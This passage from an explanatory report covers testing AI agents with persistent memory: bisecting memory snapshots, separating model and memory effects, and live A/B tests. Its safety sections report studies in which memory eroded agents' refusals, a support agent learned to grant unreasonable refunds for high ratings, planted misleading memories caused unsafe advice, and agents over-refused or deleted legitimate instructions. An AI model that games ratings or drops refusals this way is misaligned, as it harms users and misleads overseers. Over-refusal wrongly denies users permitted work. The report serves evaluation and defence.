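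Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. Their system, ACE, avoids complete rewrites by storing separate entries and using ordinary code to merge the changes. A tester can look for a collapse before running any tests, because the size of the memory is easy to record every night. If the size drops by 99% on one date, the snapshots from just before and just after the drop are the first ones to test.

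Wrong lessons can also spread gradually. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that when a new task closely resembles one in memory, an agent often produces a very similar output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and save it again, which they call *error propagation*. Even an attempt that seemed correct can be a poor guide to a later task. They suggest using the results of later tasks to judge which memories are worth keeping. The paper's 2025 version reports that choosing which memories to add and delete raised performance across three agents by an average of 10 points over simpler policies.

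Song and colleagues describe a failure in an early version of Hippo. One task asked which of a user's projects had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, and the correct answer was "N/A". The agent saved advice to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. It then retrieved this advice for three related tasks that did have answers, replied "N/A" and failed all 24 attempts. After the researchers changed how Hippo wrote its lessons, the agent saved instructions for checking the star counts instead and succeeded in all 24 attempts. They made two changes at once, so they couldn't tell which one fixed the problem.

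With this kind of error, the score may drop long after the agent saved the first bad note. The note does no harm until a similar task comes up, and the loss grows as the agent saves more copies. The date of the drop is therefore only a starting point for finding the cause.

### The halving search

If a gain appeared on one day and lasted, the tester can find that day without testing every snapshot. Programmers use the same method, called bisection, to find which change to a program introduced a bug:

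1. Test the first and last snapshots and call them *before* and *after*. Continue only if their scores clearly differ, and set a threshold halfway between them.
2. Test the snapshot midway between *before* and *after*.
3. If its score is above the threshold, the gain had already appeared, so this snapshot becomes the new *after*. If not, it becomes the new *before*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *before* and *after* are one day apart. The gain came from the changes made between those two snapshots.

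To find a loss, the tester swaps the two outcomes in step 3. Suppose the coding agent scored 55% with its stores from day 0 and 62% with those from day 64, so the threshold is 58.5%. The search might go like this:

| Midpoint | Day tested | Score | The gain appeared between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 54% | Days 32 and 64 |
| 2 | 48 | 62% | Days 32 and 48 |
| 3 | 40 | 56% | Days 40 and 48 |
| 4 | 44 | 63% | Days 40 and 44 |
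| 5 | 42 | 61% | Days 40 and 42 |
| 6 | 41 | 62% | Days 40 and 41 |

Each test halves the remaining period, so six midpoints are enough to narrow 64 days to one. If the tester runs the full set of tasks 20 times at each midpoint, the search takes 120 runs, compared with 1,280 for testing all 64 days. The first and last snapshots need another 40 runs if the tester hasn't already measured them. Doubling the period to 128 days adds only one midpoint.

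### When the search gives a wrong or misleading date

The search depends on every decision being right. If the snapshot from day 32 gets a lucky score above the threshold, the tester discards days 33 to 64 and will never find the real date. Let g be the size of the gain, s the standard deviation of a single run's score and n the number of runs per snapshot. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the threshold is exactly halfway, then:

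chance of a correct decision = Φ(g√n / 2s)

Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. For a gain of 7 points and a standard deviation of 4:

| Runs per snapshot | One decision correct | All six correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 28% |
| 4 | 96% | 78% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Twenty runs are plenty for this gain but too few for a small one. With a gain of 2 points, the chance that all six decisions are correct is 43%. The tester would need about 245 runs per snapshot to match the reliability in the last row, or 1,470 for the six midpoints. That is more runs than testing every day's snapshot 20 times would take. A sensible compromise is to do extra runs only at midpoints whose scores are close to the threshold.

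A gradual gain has no single date, but the search will still give one, and more runs won't fix this. If the agent improved steadily from 55% to 62%, its score crossed the threshold around day 32, and the search will give a date near that. But the agent gained only about 0.1 points that day, as on every other day.

The search also assumes that the score changed only once. Suppose the gain appeared on day 10, disappeared on day 30 and came back on day 50. The tester would find day 50 and miss the other two changes. If the gain hadn't come back, the first and last snapshots would have equal scores and the tester would have no reason to search.

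Dong and colleagues recorded a real example of such reversals. They used an adapted version of ExpeL, with up to three attempts at each task and a list of at most 20 insights. As the agent worked through 873 engineering questions, they tested nine snapshots on a question it never practised, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe:

| Questions completed | Answer | Insights about heat and steam |
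|---|---|---|
| 97 | Right | 5 |
| 194 | Wrong | 6 |
| 291 | Right | 4 |
| 388 | Right | 3 |
| 485 | Right | 1 |
| 582 | Wrong | 0 |
| 679 | Wrong | 0 |
| 776 | Wrong | 0 |
| 873 | Wrong | 0 |

A halving search between the first and last of these snapshots would test those at 485, 679 and 582 questions, and place the loss between 485 and 582. That correctly dates the lasting loss but misses the earlier failure and recovery. A tester with only the first three snapshots would see a right answer at both ends and conclude that nothing had changed.

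To avoid these mistakes, the tester can first run a few evenly spaced snapshots. For the coding agent, testing days 16, 32 and 48 would take 60 runs. A gradual gain would show up as a series of small steps, and the gain that came and went would appear on day 16 but not on days 32 and 48. If the score changes in only one of the four intervals, a halving search within those 16 days takes four midpoints, or 80 runs. That brings the total to 140 runs, only 20 more than the original search. The tester can still miss changes that start and end between two tested days.

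### Confirming the date

The tester now has two neighbouring snapshots, from days 40 and 41, with different scores. Some of the difference may be luck, just as the best of several skill libraries may owe some of its score to luck. The first check is to run both snapshots again, preferably on test tasks that weren't used in the search.

If the difference holds up, the tester lists everything that changed in the stores between the two dates. Suppose the agent wrote the note about starting the database, saved a script and edited three old notes. Adding all of these changes to the day-40 snapshot would just recreate day 41, so the tester moves them one at a time or in small groups:

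| Stores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Day 40 | 55% |
| Day 40 plus the database note | 61% |
| Day 41 without the database note | 56% |
| Day 41 | 62% |

Adding the note raises the score by 6 points and removing it lowers the score by 6, so the note accounts for most of the gain. If removing it had lowered the score but adding it alone had not helped, the note would probably depend on something else from that day, such as the script. If adding it had helped but removing it had made no difference, another change from that day probably gave the agent the same information.

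The tester should also remove the note from the newest snapshot. If the score stays at 62%, the agent has probably learned the same thing again since day 41. The gain still began on that day, but the company could now delete the note without lowering the score.

A loss can come from something the agent added as well as from something it deleted. In the BabyAI experiment, all the old insights were still in memory, so a search for missing notes would have found nothing. The tester would have to remove the new insights and see whether the old score came back. After a collapse like the one in Dynamic Cheatsheet, the tester would restore the old text instead.

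Dong and colleagues attribute the wrong answers about the steam pipe to the loss of insights about heat. As the stream moved on to electrical engineering, new insights replaced the old ones. The past examples the agent retrieved remained just as relevant, so poor retrieval seems an unlikely cause. But the agent also got the question wrong when it had six insights about heat, the most at any point, and it had only one attempt per snapshot. Putting the five insights from the first snapshot back into the last one and asking the question many times would test this explanation directly.

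### When the model changed as well

During three months of use, the provider may also have updated the base model. The company then sees one rise in its agent's score that could come from the new memory, the new model or the two together. To separate them, the tester runs the old and new snapshots on both models, with the same scaffold and tasks. With invented scores:

| | Old model | New model |
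|---|---|---|
| Old memory | 50% | 55% |
| New memory | 58% | 70% |

The new memory alone adds 8 points and the new model alone adds 5. Together they add 20, which leaves 7 points that neither change produces alone:

interaction = 70 − 58 − 55 + 50 = 7

This is the same calculation as for ExpeL's two stores, except that the model replaces one of the stores. The new memory adds 8 points with the old model and 15 with the new one, perhaps because the new model acts on notes that the old one didn't. The interaction can also be negative, as it would be if one of the weaker models in *REM* were replaced with one of the strongest.

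Measuring the 7-point interaction, like the one in ExpeL, takes more runs than measuring an ordinary gain. If a single run has a standard deviation of 4 points, the interaction has a standard error of 1.8 points with 20 runs for each combination. With one run each, the standard error is 8 points, which is larger than the interaction.

The result of the halving search also depends on which model runs the snapshots. Running every old snapshot on today's model shows when the memory became useful to that model. If the old model couldn't use an important note from day 41, users would have noticed no improvement until the new model arrived on day 60. To find out what users experienced, the tester has to run each snapshot on the model in use on its date.

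Both tests require the old model, which providers eventually withdraw. The best time to fill in the table is therefore the week of the update, when the company can still run all four combinations.

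## Comparisons in agents already in use, including changes in safety

A tester can give every snapshot of the agent the same bugs to fix, but in everyday use the agent gets each bug only once. Its success rate may therefore change simply because the bugs became easier or harder.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, had an agent with a growing memory answer 1,867 emails from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, covering January 2000 to August 2001. An automated judge counted unsafe replies, such as ones that leaked private information or made promises the agent had no authority to make. The count rose over time, but it also rose for an agent without memory, because Enron was close to collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. Therefore, only the gap between the two agents could be due to memory.

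### What live use changes

Users adapt to an agent that remembers. After a few weeks, developers using the coding agent no longer explain the local database and just write "run the tests". A fresh instance given the same request lacks the explanation people would give an agent they knew was new, so part of the measured gain comes from the shorter requests. The tester can estimate how much by repeating some tasks with the explanation a new colleague would get.

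The stores also hold private data, such as customers' names or a password that someone pasted into a conversation, and every test copy duplicates it. If the tester replaces the names in the notes, the recorded tasks need the same replacements, or the agent may not find the relevant notes.

Switching memory off can also harm the service. If the coding agent completes 62% of its tasks with its stores and 55% without them, it fails about seven more tasks in every 100 it runs without memory. Some of these failures could be serious, for example if the missing note was a warning that customers are using a certain server.

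### Three ways to run the comparison

| Design | What happens | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Both instances redo recorded tasks in isolated copies | The tester can repeat each task many times | Nobody can answer a new question from the agent |
| Random withholding | A random draw decides which live sessions run without memory | It measures the effect on real users | Some users get a worse agent |
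| Silent copy | A fresh instance also does each live task, but nobody uses its work | Both instances face the same task under the same conditions | Users never react to the fresh instance's work |

Replay suits coding. The tester restores the repository to its state before a bug was fixed, gives both instances the original request and runs the project's tests on the results. The agent's memory must also date from before the fix. Conversations are harder to replay, because the fresh instance may ask something the recorded user never answered. A language model can play the user, but the result then depends partly on how realistic that model's answers are.

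When both instances have done the same task, the tester can also compare the two records to find out why they differ. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) looked at tasks that an agent solved in all three runs without memory but failed with it. A language model found the first turn where the runs diverged and judged the cause. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, most often because the item itself was wrong. It found no link to memory in the rest, so some may have been due to chance.

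With random withholding, each task runs only once, so differences in difficulty cancel out only over many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 62% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 770 tasks in each group. Withholding memory from 770 tasks would also result in about 54 fewer successes. A single company might need years to collect that many bugs, but a software provider with thousands of customers could do it in days.

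Random withholding can also underestimate the gain from memory, because a session without memory still reads code and comments that the agent wrote in sessions with memory. Assigning whole repositories to either the memory group or the no-memory group avoids most of this problem, but the test then needs many repositories.

The silent copy leaves no user worse off, though it roughly doubles the computing bill. The tester has to stop it from sending emails, closing tickets or changing shared files. Since no developer decides whether to accept its work, the tester needs another way to judge it, such as automated tests or reviewers who don't know which instance wrote the code.

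### GitHub's live test of Copilot memory

GitHub (2026) used live withholding on its coding assistant, Copilot, and described the results in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*. Copilot's agents can save short, useful facts about a repository, with citations to the lines of code that support them. For example, the agent that reviews code might notice that a version number must match in three files. At the start of a later session, the scaffold adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, and the agent is supposed to check the cited lines before relying on a memory.

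GitHub first tested the system offline. Agents did varied old tasks in each repository and saved what they learned. Copilot then reviewed later pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. GitHub included many memories from abandoned work to make the store as messy as a real one. Memory raised precision, the share of Copilot's comments that were correct, by 3%, and recall, the share of problems it found, by 4%.

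It then ran A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product in live use:

| Agent | Outcome | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot coding agent | Pull requests that developers merged | 83% | 90% |
| Copilot code review | Comments that got positive feedback | 75% | 77% |

Only 17% of the coding agent's pull requests failed without memory, so its normalised gain is 7/17, or 41%. GitHub reports a p-value below 0.00001 for both differences, so chance is very unlikely to explain them, but it doesn't report how many pull requests it counted. To reach that p-value, a simple test would need at least about 930 pull requests per group for the coding agent, and at least about 18,000 ratings per group for the smaller difference in code review.

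These estimates assume that every result is independent, which may be false if most of them came from a few busy repositories. GitHub doesn't report how long the tests ran, whether it assigned memory by session, user or repository, or whether the agents without memory could still save new facts. Without these details, nobody outside the company can check the p-values or tell how much old work in the repository helped the group without memory.

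The outcomes are also indirect, since a developer may merge a pull request that later turns out to have a bug, or reject a correct one because it doesn't follow the team's conventions. Still, the merge rate measures real users' decisions, which no benchmark score does. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a rise in Copilot's success rate over time would be, although GitHub was measuring a product it sells.

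Copilot's expiry rule complicates longer tests. When GitHub (2026) opened the memory system to all paying customers as a preview in January, memories expired after 28 days. GitHub's documentation now applies the limit to unused entries, and the timer may restart when Copilot validates and uses an entry. If a tester withholds memory from everyone working on a repository for more than 28 days, the system will delete the memories, so the tester will have wiped the store instead of withholding it.

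### Letta's tests with memory from working agents

Letta's benchmark compares how well different models use and maintain the same memory, which built up in real work. It doesn't measure what that memory adds. Letta's engineers look for common failures in records of working agents and write artificial tasks that could trigger those failures. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades each conversation against a list of criteria.

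Letta's account doesn't give separate scores for the original memories and the tidied versions, and it doesn't describe a run with an empty memory. The benchmark therefore can't show how much the mess in the agents' notes hurts their performance, or whether they work better because of what they have stored. Letta sells a scaffold for agents with memory, so both comparisons would be useful to its customers.

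The examples show that models can handle the same notes differently. In one, an agent's memory held three dated corrections about office orders when a new complaint arrived. Anthropic's Fable 5 replaced them with a general rule, while GPT-5.6 Luna added a fourth correction. In another, Sonnet 5 treated a legitimate standing instruction in its memory as a planted attack and deleted it. A company that moves old notes to a new model should check that the model follows them.

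### Refusals before and after an agent gains memory

An agent that gets better at its job can also become more willing to do things it should refuse. In Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the researchers call unintended harmful changes of this kind "misevolution". They gave SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes strategies from its past work, 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. It ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and went through the problems three times. They then tested it on the 160 requests for malicious code in RedCode-Gen:

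| Condition | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before gaining memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With memory | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With memory "for reference only" | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The agent refused 72 fewer requests when it had memory, but only 32 more attacks succeeded. In the other 40 cases it neither refused nor produced a working attack. A tester who counted only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the drop in refusals.

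The "before" run wasn't quite a fresh instance, because the prompts differed. The researchers told the model in both runs that it was a helpful coding assistant, but in the run with memory they also told it to use the stored strategies to help complete the current task. That instruction might make a model less likely to refuse even if the store were empty.

The third row of the table supports this concern. When the researchers kept the memories but told the agent to treat them as references and make its own decision, the refusal rate rose by 12.5 points. So the wording around the memories matters, and the 45-point fall can't all be attributed to their content. A better test would run the agent with the full prompt and an empty memory store, then again with filler memories.

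Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer service agent with Qwen2.5-72B over 100 rounds, and gave it the same ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Snapshot tests can show when a change like this happened. With only ten requests, though, each request changes the rate by 10 points, so researchers would need repeated runs to confirm how sudden the drop was.

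Their test of stored tools has no baseline. Agents first did a harmless task, such as writing a tool to unpack an archive, and then a similar task where a malicious file could exploit a carelessly written tool. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe, but a fresh agent might have written an equally unsafe tool on the spot. To measure the danger the skill library adds, a tester would also have to run the second task with the library empty.

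### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind ExpeL, includes the filler control that the earlier work lacked. The agents learned only from harmless tasks on simulated websites or in simulated homes. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks, with and without the stored experience. Using Agent Workflow Memory, all seven models completed more harmful tasks on all three benchmarks after gaining experience. The increases ranged from 1.8 to 14 points.

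For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the retrieved experience with extra detail in the system instructions, so that the prompt was just as long. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks in BrowserART that succeeded, this time using ReasoningBank:

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
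| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

For GPT-4o, the increase splits like this:

51 − 37 = (51 − 38) + (38 − 37) = 13 + 1

The content of the experience accounts for 13 points and the longer prompt for 1. This is stronger evidence than SE-Agent's results that harmless memories themselves can weaken safety. Zhao and colleagues explain that the memories all describe how to complete tasks and include no examples of when to stop. Retrieving more of them at once made GPT-4o even less safe.

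Experience can also make an agent better at harmful tasks it was already willing to do. The researchers read the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from safe to unsafe on SafeAgentBench's household tasks. In 38.9% of them, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the memory, the agent had failed because the simulator couldn't use its answer. These cases count as a loss of safety, but the agent's judgement may not have changed. Reporting refusals separately from successful attacks helps show whether an agent has become more willing to do harmful tasks or only better at them.

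The baseline matters just as much when researchers plant bad memories. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mixed correct memory entries with misleading ones, such as a story about coffee curing a headache. On 108 requests for advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers 67.0% of the time with this memory and 27.3% without it. On 83 tasks with tools, the planted memories made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, which was unsafe 77.1% of the time with memory and 78.3% without it.

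### Testing safety as memory grows

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used both snapshots and a run without memory. They replayed a stream of office work to an agent, pausing after every 200 messages to give it the same 40 test messages without letting it save anything. They counted a violation as caused by memory only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved item.

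One retrieved summary combined two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. No single email contained that promise, so a search for a false memory would have found nothing.

In simulated medical and university offices, agents that searched widely through old messages reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50% as their memory grew, while agents that mostly used recent messages stayed at about 10% to 20%. The test used messages that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so these rates are much higher than they would be in an ordinary office. Shuffling the messages didn't remove the upward trend, which suggests the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

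The automated judge exaggerated the effect of memory. A person checked 855 pairs of replies, and the published counts give these rates of unsafe replies:

| Reviewer | Without memory | With memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |
| Automated judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |

Both reviewers found that memory made the agents less safe, but the judge's estimate of the effect was almost twice the other reviewer's. The judge often objected to normal office work and sometimes reported a leak that wasn't in the reply. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that such errors don't increase with the size of the memory, so the upward trend in unsafe behavior is real. Checking a sample by hand at each memory size would test that assumption.

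In a second experiment, with the personal agents OpenClaw and SecLaw, the researchers avoided the need for a judge by putting unique fake passwords in the agents' files and searching for them in everything the agents wrote. Agents with more routine notes exposed a password more often in all seven combinations of model and agent. With GPT-5.4, the rate reached two of 20 tasks (10%) on OpenClaw and six of 20 (30%) on SecLaw.

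Even with no routine notes, the agent in that experiment was not a fresh instance, because it still had its own note describing an unsafe procedure. The experiment measures whether other memories make the agent more likely to follow that note. Measuring the effect of the note itself would require a run without it. A tester could use the same fake passwords with the coding agent, since it also reads configuration files.

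### Separate tests for useful work and for safety

A benchmark of bugs can show that the coding agent gained 7 points, but it doesn't test whether the agent refuses harmful requests. Adding harmful requests to the benchmark can still miss a change in safety if all the results are combined into one score. Suppose the fresh instance fixes 55% of the bugs and refuses 95% of the harmful requests, while the accumulated instance fixes 62% and refuses 88%. With equal numbers of bugs and harmful requests, both instances score 75% overall, even though the accumulated instance is 7 points better at fixing bugs and 7 points worse at refusing harmful requests.

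The tester also needs harmless requests that look risky, because an agent can score well on safety by refusing too much. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o memories of refusing harmful tasks, it completed fewer harmful tasks, but also fewer harmless ones. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar effect with past refusals in the conversation history instead of a memory store. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B refused only 0.8%.

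Memory can also reduce unnecessary refusals without making an agent less safe. *Membrane* (2026) added a memory of past cases to a guard, a model that screens requests before an agent acts on them. On XSTest, a set of safe and harmful requests, memory reduced the share of safe requests the guard wrongly refused from 16.0% to 9.1%. The share of harmful requests it blocked was almost unchanged, at 89.5% without memory and 89.7% with it. Without the results on harmful requests, the drop in wrong refusals could have meant only that the guard had become more permissive.

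The harmful requests should include some that relate to what the agent has stored. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that even a true memory about a user can make a harmful request seem legitimate. A note that a developer often works on the payment system might make the coding agent less suspicious when someone using that developer's account asks for customers' card details. A general list of harmful requests would miss this, because neither the note nor the request looks dangerous by itself.

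Safety tests should run on an isolated copy of the agent with fake accounts, because harmful requests should not be sent to an agent with real access. Shao and colleagues recommend running the tests automatically whenever an agent changes its own memory or tools, before the change goes live, and keeping a tested earlier version to return to. An agent like the coding agent may save several notes a day, so a company could run a small set of tests each night and the full set before a large reorganisation of the memory.
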